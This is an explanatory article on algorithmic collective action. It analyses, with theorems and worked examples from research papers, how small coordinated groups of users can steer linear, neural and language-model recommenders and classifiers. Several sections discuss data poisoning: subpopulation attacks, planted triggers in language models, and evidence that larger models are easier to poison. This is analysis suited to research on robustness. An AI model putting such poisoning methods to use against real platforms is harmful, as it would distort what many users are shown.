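| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 21 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 5.1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 45 | 7 | 1 | 0.66 |

Both methods are linear in a user's ratings and use the same data, so the jump comes entirely from the rule for discarding weak patterns.

In EASE itself, the extra accounts would not raise the target's score for anyone. An account that contains only the target does not change any pair count, and the target's own count cancels out of the weights used to compute its score, as in the example with two films. So 22 identical accounts could have an abrupt effect, a gradual effect or no effect, depending on which linear recommender a platform uses.

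### When mainstream users help a small group

Real users usually have more than one film in their histories. Fedorova and colleagues therefore study mainstream users who keep their own ratings and add one for a film they do not care about, so that the recommender can suggest it to its fans.

They first show what happens without a collective. Suppose mainstream and minority users like entirely separate sets of items, and α lies between the weakest mainstream component and the strongest minority one. Then every mainstream user gets a favourite item, while every minority user gets a popular item they have no interest in (Theorem 3.1).

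Now *m* mainstream users all give the target the same rating, η, where they would otherwise have given it zero. The target's fans like nothing else. Theorem 3.2 guarantees that the fans get the target, and that mainstream users still get their favourites, if two conditions hold. First, η must be lower than every mainstream user's rating of their favourite item. Second,

α² < min(σ², η²m + F) − η√q × V.

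Here σ is the singular value of the weakest mainstream component, F is the sum of the fans' squared ratings, q is the number of popular items, and V is the largest total rating that members give to any one popular item. The term η²m + F is the strength of the target's own pattern. The subtraction accounts for the overlap between that pattern and what members already like.

An example shows the range of ratings that works. Let there be 10,000 mainstream viewers and 100 popular films, with 100 viewers who rate each film 1 and nothing else. Each film then has a component with a singular value of 10. The target again has four fans, and α is again 5. Two viewers of each popular film join the collective, making 200 members, or 2% of users. The second condition becomes

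25 < min(100, 200η² + 4) − 20η,

which holds, together with the first condition, for ratings between about 0.38 and 1. If members rated the target above 1, the recommender would show it to them in place of their own favourites.

The guarantee is somewhat conservative, since solving this example exactly puts the threshold at about 0.33. Just below it, the fans' predicted rating for the target is less than 0.01, and they still get a popular film. Just above it, their predicted rating is 1. Mainstream viewers outside the collective then have a predicted rating of zero for the target, so they notice no change. The collective has got the film recommended to its existing fans, which is a different aim from winning it a new audience.

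Whether the same linear recommender responds with a jump or a gradual rise also depends on who the 200 members are. Suppose they are instead all the viewers of just two popular films. The target's pattern then largely merges with the two films' patterns, which the recommender already keeps. The fans' predicted rating for the target rises gradually, to 0.12 when members give it 0.25, 0.35 when they give it 0.5 and 0.54 when they give it 0.75. The target overtakes the two popular films in the fans' predictions when members rate it at about 0.49.

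### How realistic the threshold is

Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, since tastes rarely divide so cleanly and members would find it hard to agree on one rating. Their procedure for finding a rating that works requires seven quantities that users could only estimate, including α and the strength of the weakest mainstream component. They prove that the procedure tolerates small errors in most of these estimates.

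They also analyse a looser version in which minority users like some popular items too, but it has demanding conditions of its own. In a catalogue of 100 items, the squared singular value of the weakest popular component has to be more than 5,600 times the total rating of the best-liked niche item. If four fans each rate that niche item 1, and each popular item has a separate audience whose members all rate it 1, every popular item needs an audience of more than 22,600. Their experiment with a language model that recommends books suggests that collectives can help niche readers outside these conditions, but it does not test the threshold.

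Some current linear recommenders use hard cutoffs. Mallea and colleagues describe SVD-AE, an extension of EASE that keeps only the strongest components. In their tests, it was the best method for short lists on two of three data sets. They attribute its robustness to noise to this selection, but the selection could also discard a small group's taste, which can be as weak a pattern as noise. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes variants, named MRF and SANSA, that save computation by making the weight table sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. If such a method sets small weights to zero, a collective may see no effect until its weight is large enough to be kept.

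Developers often fix the number of components in advance instead of setting a minimum strength. A group's pattern then has to be stronger than the weakest one the recommender keeps, which it replaces. Suppose the weakest pattern comes from 25 people who each give one obscure film a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, so its singular value is 5. If 26 accounts do the same for another film, their pattern replaces it, and the 25 people stop being recommended the film they like, though none of them has changed anything.

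## Why flexible models can learn a small group's signal

The theoretical reason to expect complex models to be easier to steer comes from work on classifiers. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, which also introduced the résumé experiment, proves that a very small collective can control a classifier's output if its signal is rare in everyone else's data and the classifier comes close to always picking the most probable label. The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem, but flexibility matters because a model that cannot represent the signal will not meet the second condition.

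### What the theorem guarantees

Hardt and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture,

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where α is the participation share, P* is the distribution of the members' altered data and P₀ that of ordinary data. Each member adds the signal to their features and changes their label to the target. Success, S(α), is the fraction of ordinary people whom the classifier would give the target label if they too carried the signal. Theorem 1 states that

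S(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − α)/α × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε) × ξ.

The rarity term ξ is the largest fraction of ordinary data that may already contain the signal. Δ is the largest amount by which another label's probability can exceed the target's among ordinary people with the signal, so Δ is 1 if some of them always have the same other label. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, which has ε = 0.

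For the best possible classifier, the proof compares how much data carries each label. At any input *x* that contains the signal, members supply αP*(x) of the data, all with the target label. Ordinary people supply (1 − α)P₀(x), in which another label leads the target by at most Δ. The collective can therefore fail only at inputs where αP*(x) is no larger than (1 − α)ΔP₀(x). Summing over these inputs shows that it fails in at most (1 − α)/α × Δ × ξ of cases.

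Suppose 1% of users take part, Δ is 1 and ε is 0. If 0.01% of ordinary data contains the signal, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or about 99%. If 1% of ordinary data contains it, the guaranteed rate falls to 1 − 99 × 0.01, or 1%. To guarantee 90% success, the collective would need about 0.1% of users in the first case and 9% in the second.

Actual success can be much higher than the guarantee. If everyone with the signal looked identical to the classifier, the members in the second case would supply 1% of the data and the other people with the signal would supply 0.99%. The members would narrowly outnumber the others, so the success rate would be 100%.

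*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) proves bounds for finite data sets in which success rises in steps, because each input has its own threshold. Suppose the signal is an unusual word and the classifier also considers which of three equally large industries a person works in. Of all ordinary profiles, 0.03% combine the word with the first industry, 0.3% with the second and 3% with the third, and none of these has the target label. With unlimited data, the best classifier would switch to the target label in the first industry when the participation share passes about 0.09%, in the second at 0.9% and in the third at 8.3%. At a 1% share, the collective would succeed with two thirds of people, although Theorem 1 guarantees no success until the share passes 3.2%. With many such steps close together, the response curve would look smooth,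 so even a perfectly flexible classifier need not respond abruptly.

The theorem also assumes that members are a random sample of users, but fans of a particular singer are not a random sample. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for classifiers. Its guarantees weaken in proportion to how much the members' original data differ from everyone else's.

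### From labels to songs

A model that predicts the next song in a playlist is in effect a classifier with one label per song, so one can apply the theorem to it, although Hardt and colleagues did not test a recommender. Suppose each member of the collective adds a certain well-known song to their playlist and follows it with the target song. The well-known song is the signal, and 1% of ordinary playlists contain it. Listeners follow it with many different songs, so even the most common one might come next only 3% of the time. Δ is then 0.03 instead of 1, and a collective with 1% of playlists is guaranteed a success rate of at least 97%.

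This would make the target the model's first choice only for listeners who have just heard the well-known song. The calculation also assumes that the model is the best possible predictor for that song. Still, it suggests that small groups may be more powerful in recommendation than in tasks where most inputs have one clear answer.

Competing patterns matter even more when members cannot change their labels. The guarantee then depends on *p*, the lowest probability of the target label for any ordinary input, and for the best classifier it becomes

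S(α) > 1 − (1 − p)/(pα) × ξ.

With α at 1% and ξ at 0.01%, this gives 99% if *p* is 50%, 91% if *p* is 10% and 1% if *p* is 1%. Hardt and colleagues checked this on the résumés by replacing some labels with random ones, so that every kind of résumé sometimes had the target label. Even a small fraction of random labels let collectives that changed only their text control the model's top prediction much more often.

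### When a model cannot represent the signal

A classifier with a positive ε may pick a label whose probability is up to 2ε below that of the most probable label. For example, if one label has a probability of 60% and another 40%, picking the second requires an ε of at least 0.1. Every classifier satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The table shows the guarantee for a collective with 1% of users and Δ = 1.

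| ε | Signal in 0.01% of ordinary data | Signal in 0.1% of ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 51% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | None | None |

A very rare signal can therefore succeed even with a fairly poor classifier, as long as the classifier can learn the signal, which some linear models can't. Suppose a linear classifier's only inputs are whether a résumé has a photo and whether it has a border. Half of ordinary résumés have both and half have neither. Group members who have neither add a photo, and those who have both remove the photo, so every member ends up with exactly one of the two. They all change their label to the target label, which nobody else has.

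The best possible classifier would give the target label to every résumé with exactly one of the two features, however small the collective. Logistic regression with one weight per feature can't learn this rule. A photo is evidence for the target label if there is no border and evidence against it if there is a border. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so both weights are zero. With 1% of people in the collective, the model assigns everyone a 1% probability of the target label, and the collective's success rate stays at zero until half of all people have joined.

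The developer could fix this by adding a third input that is 1 when a résumé has exactly one of the two features. The model would still be linear, but it would have a separate weight for the signal and could learn it from a few examples. A neural network can build such a combination during training without the developer's help. For a collective, the main advantage of flexible models is that more kinds of signal will work on them.

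Many signals need no such construction. EASE already gives an obscure marker film its own weights, and a linear résumé classifier with a weight for each character does the same for a rare character.

One can estimate how many members that classifier would need. Suppose 23% of ordinary résumés have the target label, nobody outside the collective uses the chosen character, and its weight *w* carries a penalty of (λ/2)w². Leaving aside the other words in the résumés, training a logistic regression gives

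m(1 − p) = λw,

where *m* is the number of members and *p* is now the predicted probability of the target label for a résumé with the character. Without the character, the odds against the target are 77 to 23. To bring *p* up to 50%, *w* has to reach the logarithm of 77/23, which is 1.21, so the collective needs about 2.4λ members. That is three people if λ is 1, 25 if it is 10 and about 240 if it is 100.

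In this simplified model, all résumés with the character get the same score, so success would jump from 0 to 100% at that point. In a real classifier, the other words would also affect the scores, so success would rise more gradually. A linear model can thus have a threshold much like the one Karan and colleagues found in their language model, and the penalty largely determines where it lies.

The total number of résumés has almost no effect on this threshold. A hundred members could be as effective among a million résumés as among 20,000, though their share would be fifty times smaller. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Manoj and Blum (2021) that a fixed number of altered examples can be enough to plant a signal in a two-class model with enough capacity to memorize. Gauthier and colleagues note that, in the same work, linear models with more parameters than they need have more of this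 capacity and are more susceptible. Adding parameters can therefore make even a linear model easier to steer.

A flexible model also has to be trained well enough to learn the signal. For example, the 50 web developers who used a curly bracket had no success. The bracket was so rare in ordinary résumés that ξ was at most about 0.12%, and the theorem would have guaranteed them a success rate of at least 52% with the best possible classifier. The language model was far from the best possible classifier on these résumés. The members already outnumbered everyone else who used the bracket, so the threshold depended on how much the model learned from 50 examples.

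### Full control of a linear model

Another theorem by Hardt and colleagues favours simple models. It covers models trained on a convex loss, meaning that the error has a single valley and training always ends at the bottom. Logistic regression has such a loss. The collective first chooses the exact model it wants, then submits data that cancel out the pull of everyone else's data away from that model. Its members have to make up at most

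G₀ / (G₀ + G*)

of users, where G₀ is the strength of the pull from ordinary data at the chosen model and G* is that of the members' data.

The simplest case is a model that predicts a film's average rating. Suppose ordinary viewers give the film an average of 3 stars, and a collective wants the average to be 3.1. Ordinary ratings are on average 0.1 below that target, and members' 5-star ratings are 1.9 above it, so their pulls balance when members make up 0.1/(0.1 + 1.9), or 5%, of viewers. If the site accepted ratings of 13 stars, 1% would be enough.

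The response is gradual in this example because ratings stop at five stars. EASE also has a convex loss, but its users can enter only ones and zeros, which may not be enough to produce the model they want. Neural networks usually have a non-convex loss. For them, Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result only if the collective can change its data at every step of training and there is a path from the original model to the desired one along which ordinary data do not pull the model too strongly. So if members can submit any data, full control is easier to guarantee in theory for a linear model than for a neural network.

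### Changing the answer for a whole subgroup

Subpopulation poisoning is closer to what a fan group usually wants than the résumé experiment is. The attacker changes training data to alter a classifier's answers for a whole subgroup whose members do nothing unusual.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). By adding only 126 images to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they raised the error rate on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. Adding 29 images to a set of face photographs raised the error rate for one subgroup by 50%. They also proved that classifiers based on local decisions are inherently vulnerable. These include the nearest-neighbour method, a very simple technique that Yan and Van Roy also found easy to manipulate in recommendation.

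Karan and colleagues expect influence to grow with complexity, based on *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024). That paper argues that larger models memorize more, so their predictions for a small subgroup depend more on that subgroup's own training examples. Its theorem covers the extreme case of a two-class learner that treats everyone in a subgroup alike and makes as few errors as possible on its training data. Such a learner predicts whichever label is more common in the subgroup, so an attacker who flips more than half of the subgroup's labels changes the prediction for all of it.

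If the training data are expected to contain *m* examples from a subgroup, an attacker who can flip up to 2*m* labels succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−9*m*/5). This is because 2*m* flips are enough to change a majority of the subgroup's labels unless the data contain at least four times as many of its examples as expected, which happens with probability at most exp(−9*m*/5). With five expected examples, the probability of success is above 99.9%.

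This theorem doesn't depend on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues connect it to size by citing earlier evidence that large neural networks memorize unusual examples, and they list linear models with excess parameters among the learners that can behave locally. To test the connection, they ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on classifiers of different sizes. The table shows how much more accuracy the largest models lost on the targeted subgroups than the smallest ones did, averaged over subgroups.

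| Data | Models | Extra loss with half of the subgroup's labels flipped | Extra loss with two thirds flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (personal records) | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Four BERT language models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA (gender in photographs) | Three image networks | 0% | 22% |

These are relative differences. If the smallest model's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, a loss 82% larger would be about 36 points.

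The Adult result is the best evidence for Karan and colleagues' claim because it comes from the data set they used for their linear case. Logistic regression and the neural networks were trained on the same records with the same flipped labels, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between the income and résumé experiments.

An experiment with artificial data suggests why the larger models lost more. Gupta and colleagues placed several subgroups on a plane and flipped labels in one of them. Logistic regression's line between the classes hardly moved, because moving it would have misclassified neighbouring subgroups with correct labels. A two-layer neural network with 300 nodes could bend its boundary around the altered subgroup without misclassifying the neighbours.

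The effect of model size depends on the subgroup. On a subgroup of 314 comments annotated "nontoxic" and "buddhist", accuracy fell by 2% in BERT Tiny and 82% in BERT Medium. On the smallest subgroups, even the strongest attacks did little damage to any of the models tested on comments and photographs. On the largest, the attacks did serious damage to all the models, which differed by only 2% for comments and 1% for photographs when two thirds of the labels were flipped. Under that attack, the larger DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 comment subgroups, but not on the other 11.

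The attacks were also much heavier than most fan campaigns. Flipping two thirds of the labels in the 314-comment subgroup meant changing about 209. In music, this would be like recruiting most of a niche genre's listeners to influence what the rest hear. A campaign by 1% of those listeners would be a very different test. Since all these models are classifiers, the results also do not show whether size has the same effect on a ranked list, where a song can gain listeners without coming first.

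Most of the evidence on language models also suggests that larger models tend to be easier to influence through altered training data. Wan and colleagues found this in 2023, according to a summary by Gupta and colleagues. Bowen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for several model families, except Google's Gemma-2. In both studies, the researchers planted a specific trigger, as the résumé collectives did, rather than targeting a natural subgroup.

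### Training can weaken a collective

Models of the same size can respond differently to coordinated changes if developers train them differently. Battiloro and colleagues report that *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov and colleagues, 2024) studied how a firm's choice of learning algorithm affects a collective's success. In the résumé experiment, fewer passes over the data made collectives less successful. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cinà and colleagues in which classifiers with a stronger penalty on their weights were generally more resistant to poisoning but slightly less accurate on unaltered data.

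Privacy protection has a similar effect. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) studies differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. At each step of ordinary training, every example in a batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Private training shortens any push longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the pushes.

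Suppose a batch has 99 ordinary examples that each push a parameter down by 0.1, for a total of 9.9. One example from a member of the collective pushes it up by 10, because the model hasn't learned the signal yet and gets this example badly wrong. The parameter moves slightly up, in the collective's direction. If each example's push is capped at 1, the ordinary pushes stay the same but the member's shrinks from 10 to 1, so the parameter moves down instead. With typical settings, training might then add noise about as large as the member's remaining push.

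Solanki and colleagues derived lower bounds on a collective's success under private training and ran experiments with neural-network classifiers on several data sets. Private training reduced the collective's influence, though a collective could still succeed under strict privacy settings. One reason is that the protection applies to individuals and weakens for groups. Leaving aside a small allowance, a strict setting might let one person's data change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For 50 people acting together, the limit is e^5, or about 148.

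A platform that trains a large neural network with strict privacy could therefore be harder to steer than one that trains a linear model with a weak penalty. None of these studies compared the two directly.

### What mistakes reveal about the model

In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues also use their formula for rival collectives to model members who make mistakes, treating those members as the rival. In theory, the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose nobody outside the collective uses the signal and the classifier is the best possible. If 20% of members use the right character but all give the same wrong label, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1 − 20/80, or 75%. If 40% do, it falls to 33%. If they choose their labels at random, the guarantee stays at 100% because no wrong label gains an advantage.

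In the résumé experiment, using the wrong character with random labels lowered the success rate by more than the loss of correct résumés can explain. Wrong characters with the right label did much less damage. The best possible classifier would treat a wrong character as a different signal, so the mistake would only make the collective smaller. Most likely, the language model did not fully distinguish the characters, so what it learned from the wrong ones also affected its response to the right one.

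## Why a language model may treat different behaviours as the same

In the résumé experiment, two rare characters became one signal before the language model processed them. A recommender can similarly merge two songs or two films, fully or partly, sometimes without using a language model.

### One token for two characters

BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and characters. It replaces any word it can't build from these with a single "unknown" token. It probably replaced U+2E17 and U+2E18 this way.

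Suppose 10,000 people submit résumés. Five hundred of them insert an unknown character and change their label to "software developer". Another 500 insert a different unknown character and change theirs to "web developer". The model receives the unknown token in 10% of the résumés, half with each label. If the characters had separate tokens, the best possible classifier would learn both associations, and both groups would always succeed. With one shared token, the two labels are equally likely, assuming the groups' résumés are otherwise alike. One extra software developer would make the count 501 to 500, and the best classifier would then assign "software developer" to every résumé with either character. A real model's predictions would change less in response to a single résumé.

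A shared token can also combine the effects of two groups. In the résumé experiment, 100 web developers using a rare character did much better than 50. Two groups of 50 that use different unknown characters but target the same job should therefore do about as well as one group of 100. Karan and colleagues came close to testing this when they added a third collective to the experiment in which web developers and software developers used different rare characters. The third collective had the same target job as the web developers. The web developers' success rate rose, and the software developers' fell.

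Many newer language models have no unknown token because their tokenizers split unfamiliar characters into bytes. These models can tell U+2E17 from U+2E18, which are E2 B8 97 and E2 B8 98 in UTF-8. They might still partly confuse the two after seeing few examples, since the first two bytes are the same.

Recommenders that read titles can also treat different items as the same simply because they share a title. Two well-known films are called *Crash*, and a model that receives only the title can't determine which one a viewer watched. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) notes that generating titles introduces ambiguity. Giving each item its own number avoids this, but then little of what the model learns about one item carries over to related items.

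### Similar descriptions, similar vectors

A text encoder turns each item's description into a vector, and similar descriptions get similar vectors. Take a recommender that scores an item by multiplying its text vector by a set of learned weights, with no other numbers for the item itself. A training step in favour of the target adds η·x_T to the weights, where x_T is the target's vector and η is the size of the step. The scores of the target and of a lookalike with vector x_L then rise by

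η(x_T · x_T) and η(x_T · x_L).

If the target's and the lookalike's vectors both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9, a step that raises the target's score by 0.10 raises the lookalike's by 0.09. An item whose inner product with the target is 0.2 gains only 0.02. If every item had its own separate input, any two items would have an inner product of zero and the lookalike would gain nothing. The score in this example is linear, so raising one item's score can raise a similar item's score even in a linear model.

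Further training can undo part of the spillover. If some people choose the target but not the lookalike, the model can learn to separate the two items as long as their text vectors differ somewhere, which they usually do. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) tested whether someone who holds an item's text vector can identify the item by finding the most similar vector among the candidates. This method often found the right item, across several data sets and text encoders, so text vectors tend to make items similar without making them identical.

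### Shared item codes

Some recent recommenders turn each item's text vector into a short code, called a semantic ID, and are trained to generate the code of the next item. To make the code, the encoder finds the nearest of, say, 256 reference vectors and records its number. It then subtracts that vector and repeats the process with the remainder. Items with similar vectors can therefore get the same code, much as 7.341 and 7.344 both become 7, 3, 4 if only the first three digits are kept. In an advertising system, the first number might stand for food, the second might narrow this to pizza, and the third to pizza ads in English.

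When several items have the same full code, the generator gives them all the same score (*Gryphon*, 2026). In *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026), Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues measured the percentage of items that share their full code with at least one other item. The table shows their results.

| Data set | RK-Means | RQ-VAE | LETTER | QuaSID |
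|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific products | 30.5% | 20.4% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Phones and accessories | 28.5% | 14.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Beauty products | 21.6% | 8.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Yelp businesses | 15.7% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

The first two methods use only text. LETTER also uses data on which items people choose together, and QuaSID includes a penalty that pushes apart items with conflicting codes. None of the methods was short of codes, since four numbers with 256 values each allow about 4.3 billion combinations and the largest catalogue had 47,593 items. Items merged because their descriptions were alike. On Yelp, for example, 65 Starbucks branches at different addresses had the same name and description, so a method that used only this text could not separate them.

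Merged items can have quite different audiences. Zhang and colleagues selected groups of items with the same code and very similar text, and plotted them by which items people had chosen together. The groups were more spread out on this plot than on one based on text. Because they selected the groups with the most similar text, the plots show that this can happen but not how often.

The amount of merging depends on the encoder. *SIDScope* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared three encoders on one catalogue of 12,101 beauty products and found that 20.5%, 7.0% and less than 0.1% of items shared a full code. With the first encoder, 34–37% of the codes a trained recommender generated matched more than one item. The platform then needs a separate rule to choose among those items, such as picking the most popular.

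Such a rule could cause a campaign to promote an obscure item to fail. In the same catalogue, 535 of the roughly 4,000 least popular items shared a code with a more popular one. If fans of one of these items trained the model to generate its code more often, the rule would lead it to recommend the more popular item instead. This follows from how the rule works, but Ding and colleagues did not test it with a campaign.

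Shared codes can also make a campaign look more successful than it is. Studies of these recommenders often count a hit whenever the right code appears in the list. On the scientific products, RK-Means had a hit rate of 13.3% by this measure, but only 6.5% when Zhang and colleagues divided the credit among items with the same code. By the first measure, a campaign for one Starbucks branch would appear to have succeeded for all 65.

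Developers can remove full collisions. Zhang and colleagues gave every item in all four data sets a unique code by changing the last number of some codes. The changed codes kept their first three numbers, though, so a model could still apply some of what it learned about one item to the items that once shared its code. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (2025) reports that longer codes reduce collisions, and that training the encoder on people's choices as well as text reduces them further.

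### Clicks that carry over

The best evidence that clicks on one item affect predictions for another comes from Meta's advertising system. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network in which ads share learned weights if their codes begin with the same numbers. A click on one pizza ad therefore updates weights it shares with other pizza ads.

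They compared this network with one that had separate weights for every ad. Shared codes reduced the prediction error by 0.33% for ads that had not appeared in training, but by only 0.03% across all ads. The network could learn about the new ads only from other ads. In the live system, adding six features based on shared codes cut the average difference between predictions for exact copies of the same ad by 43%.

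These experiments used ordinary clicks. A coordinated group that clicked on one ad would presumably also raise the predictions for similar ads, particularly new ones with few clicks of their own, but the size of this effect is unknown.

Recommender systems also merged items before semantic IDs existed. Large platforms often have too many items to store separate weights for each, so they randomly assign items to shared sets of weights. In one of Meta's comparisons, about three ads shared each set on average. Under random sharing, a coordinated user campaign for a pizza ad could change the predictions for car insurance. Codes based on content make these effects more predictable because they spill over to similar ads.

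### Merging without text

Recommenders that use only viewing histories can also treat different items as similar. Suppose 1,000 people have watched a hit film, and 100 other people have each watched both a target film and a lookalike. Fifty of the hit's viewers form a collective and add the target to their histories. The table shows the resulting scores for someone who has watched only the hit. All the scores were zero before the collective acted.

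| Recommender | Target | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| EASE, with λ = 100 | 0.045 | −0.018 |
| EASE, with both films merged into one item | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Matrix factorization, one number per film | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| Matrix factorization, two numbers per film | 0.020 | −0.025 |

EASE learns separate weights for each film, so the campaign doesn't help the lookalike. It slightly lowers the lookalike's score, because the members watched the target but not the lookalike. Merging the two films gives the lookalike the whole gain, although the model is still linear.

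Whether matrix factorization treats two films as the same can depend on how many numbers it uses to describe each one. If the user vectors are fixed, two films with exactly the same viewers get the same vector, because the regressions that produce their vectors are identical. The campaign gives one film, the target, some viewers that the other, the lookalike, doesn't have. With one number per film, the model has little room to represent this difference, and the lookalike gets about a ninth of the target's gain. A second number allows the model to separate them. A real catalogue may have thousands of films and only 50 numbers for each, so some films will share patterns.

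Experiments have also found spillover through interaction data. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that when attackers promoted a target item through an intermediate one, altering 0.1% of the data raised the target's presence in users' top 20 from 0.54% to 0.93%. Karan and colleagues' matrix factorization also used no text. Shared patterns could also explain why collectives helped or hindered each other there, but the researchers did not test for this.

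### Adding text to a linear model

Moon, Park and Lee (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Linear Autoencoders for Recommendation*, offer a way to separate the effect of text from that of non-linearity. Their model, L³AE, first uses a language model to turn item descriptions into vectors, and computes a table of text-based weights between items, S. It then learns its final weights, B, by minimizing

‖X − XB‖² + λ_X‖B‖² + λ_T‖B − S‖², with Bᵢᵢ = 0 for every item i.

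This is EASE with an added penalty, of strength λ_T, for differing from the text-based weights. The model is still linear and has an exact solution.

With only a hit and one other film, the weight from the hit to that film becomes

(c + λ_T·s) / (n + λ_X + λ_T),

where *n* people have watched the hit, *c* have watched both films and *s* is the text-based weight. The text therefore acts like extra viewers who have watched both films. If λ_T is 50 and *s* is 0.9, it counts for 45 of them.

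This formula makes precise the idea that pretrained knowledge resists new clicks. Suppose a rival film has a text-based weight of 0.9 from the hit, the target has a weight of zero, and nobody has yet watched either film along with the hit. A collective then needs 46 members to push the target above the rival, whereas without text one member would be enough. Each member still raises the target's weight by the same amount as in EASE, provided that λ_X and λ_T add up to EASE's λ, so the text changes only the target's starting position. If the target's description suited the hit better than the rival's did, the text would help the collective.

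Using text in this form also doesn't make the model treat the two films in the earlier example as the same. Let λ_X and λ_T both be 50, and let the text-based weight between the target and the lookalike be 0.9. For members who added the target, the lookalike's score is then 0.56, up from 0.39 in EASE. For people who have watched only the hit, it remains slightly below zero. Spillover therefore depends on how a recommender uses text, even among linear models that receive the same descriptions.

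Moon and colleagues compared accuracy on three sets of Amazon reviews. The table shows recall at 20, the fraction of a user's held-out items that appear in their top 20 recommendations.

| Model | Linear? | Data used | Games | Toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Yes | Text | 15.4% | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| EASE | Yes | Interactions | 24.5% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| L³AE | Yes | Both | 27.4% | 15.7% | 24.1% |
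| SimGCL | No | Interactions | 22.9% | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| AlphaRec | No | Both | 24.8% | 11.8% | 16.8% |

Adding text made the linear model more accurate on all three data sets, and the linear model with text was more accurate than the non-linear one with text. The non-linear models had only 32 numbers per item, which may have limited their accuracy. These results don't measure steering, but researchers could study it by testing the same campaign on the last four models. Comparing EASE with L³AE would show the effect of adding text to a linear model. Comparing L³AE with AlphaRec would show how a linear and a non-linear model differ when both have text, although these two also differ in other ways.

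### Resistance from pretrained knowledge

A pretrained language model associates many films with each other before it receives any viewing data. As *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains, developers can use such a model to recommend items without training it further, so new clicks may never reach it. *LLMs as Better Recommenders with Natural Language Collaborative Signals* (2025) argues that language models' recommendations depend fundamentally on their understanding of meaning.

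Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked for resistance inside a model in *Beyond Semantic Understanding*. They gave a language model a vector for each item in a user's history, combining the item's text with an ID vector from a separately trained SASRec. The ID vector contained information about the items people choose together. They linked items by how many users they had in common, and measured how much of each layer's output was "smooth", meaning that strongly linked items had similar values.

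The smooth part shrank from layer to layer in the language model, but SASRec preserved or strengthened it. Because both are transformers, the researchers attribute the loss to pretraining on language. They describe such recommenders as "implicitly resisting the integration of collaborative information". When they added filters to preserve the smooth part, ranking accuracy improved by up to 8% over the best competing method, which suggests that the lost information was useful.

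If a language model weakens the patterns in people's choices, it might also weaken a campaign that relies on them. But the researchers froze the language model and trained only the small network that combined the two kinds of vector. A model that a platform trains on its own interaction data might preserve more of these patterns. The recommender's final step also multiplies the language model's output by the candidate item's vector, which has not passed through the language model's layers, so a campaign that changed this vector could still raise the target's score.

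Language models can also make good use of other people's choices if given them in a suitable form. Pouryousef and Montazer (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?*, compared GPT-4.1-mini with matrix factorization on MovieLens 100K. For each user, they included in the prompt some or all of the ratings from the people who had rated films most similarly. They hid a fifth of each user's ratings and checked whether the model recommended the hidden films.

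When the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the raw ratings of similar users, its recommendations got worse as they added more of these users, and were often worse than those from matrix factorization. Its recommendations improved with more users when the researchers removed films the user had already rated and asked the model to reason from the patterns. With clearly organized information, it outperformed matrix factorization. The language model did better than matrix factorization for users with few ratings but worse for users with many.

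Choosing similar users in this way is a nearest-neighbour method, the kind that Yan and Van Roy found easy to manipulate. If each prompt includes ten similar users, and 1% of all users belong to a collective whose members are spread evenly, about 10% of people would have at least one member in their prompt. If the members share a niche taste, they would appear in fewer people's prompts, but several would appear together and could recommend the same film. One of Pouryousef and Montazer's prompts also included each film's average rating and number of ratings across all users, so a collective could reach people with different tastes by changing those figures.

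## Experiments on transformer and language-model recommenders

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner were the first to show that a collective can steer a transformer recommender, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They used the public version of a model that the music service Deezer had deployed to all its users for continuing playlists. They trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States had made between 2010 and 2017, treating each playlist as one user. They picked some of these users at random as the collective, and each member added the same new song to their playlist. The song appeared nowhere else in the data. After training, they gave the model the first one to ten songs of 10,000 other playlists and counted how often it recommended the new song.

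A collective with less than 0.01% of the training data could get its song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurred equally often. Collectives with as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25.

### Forty times a very small number

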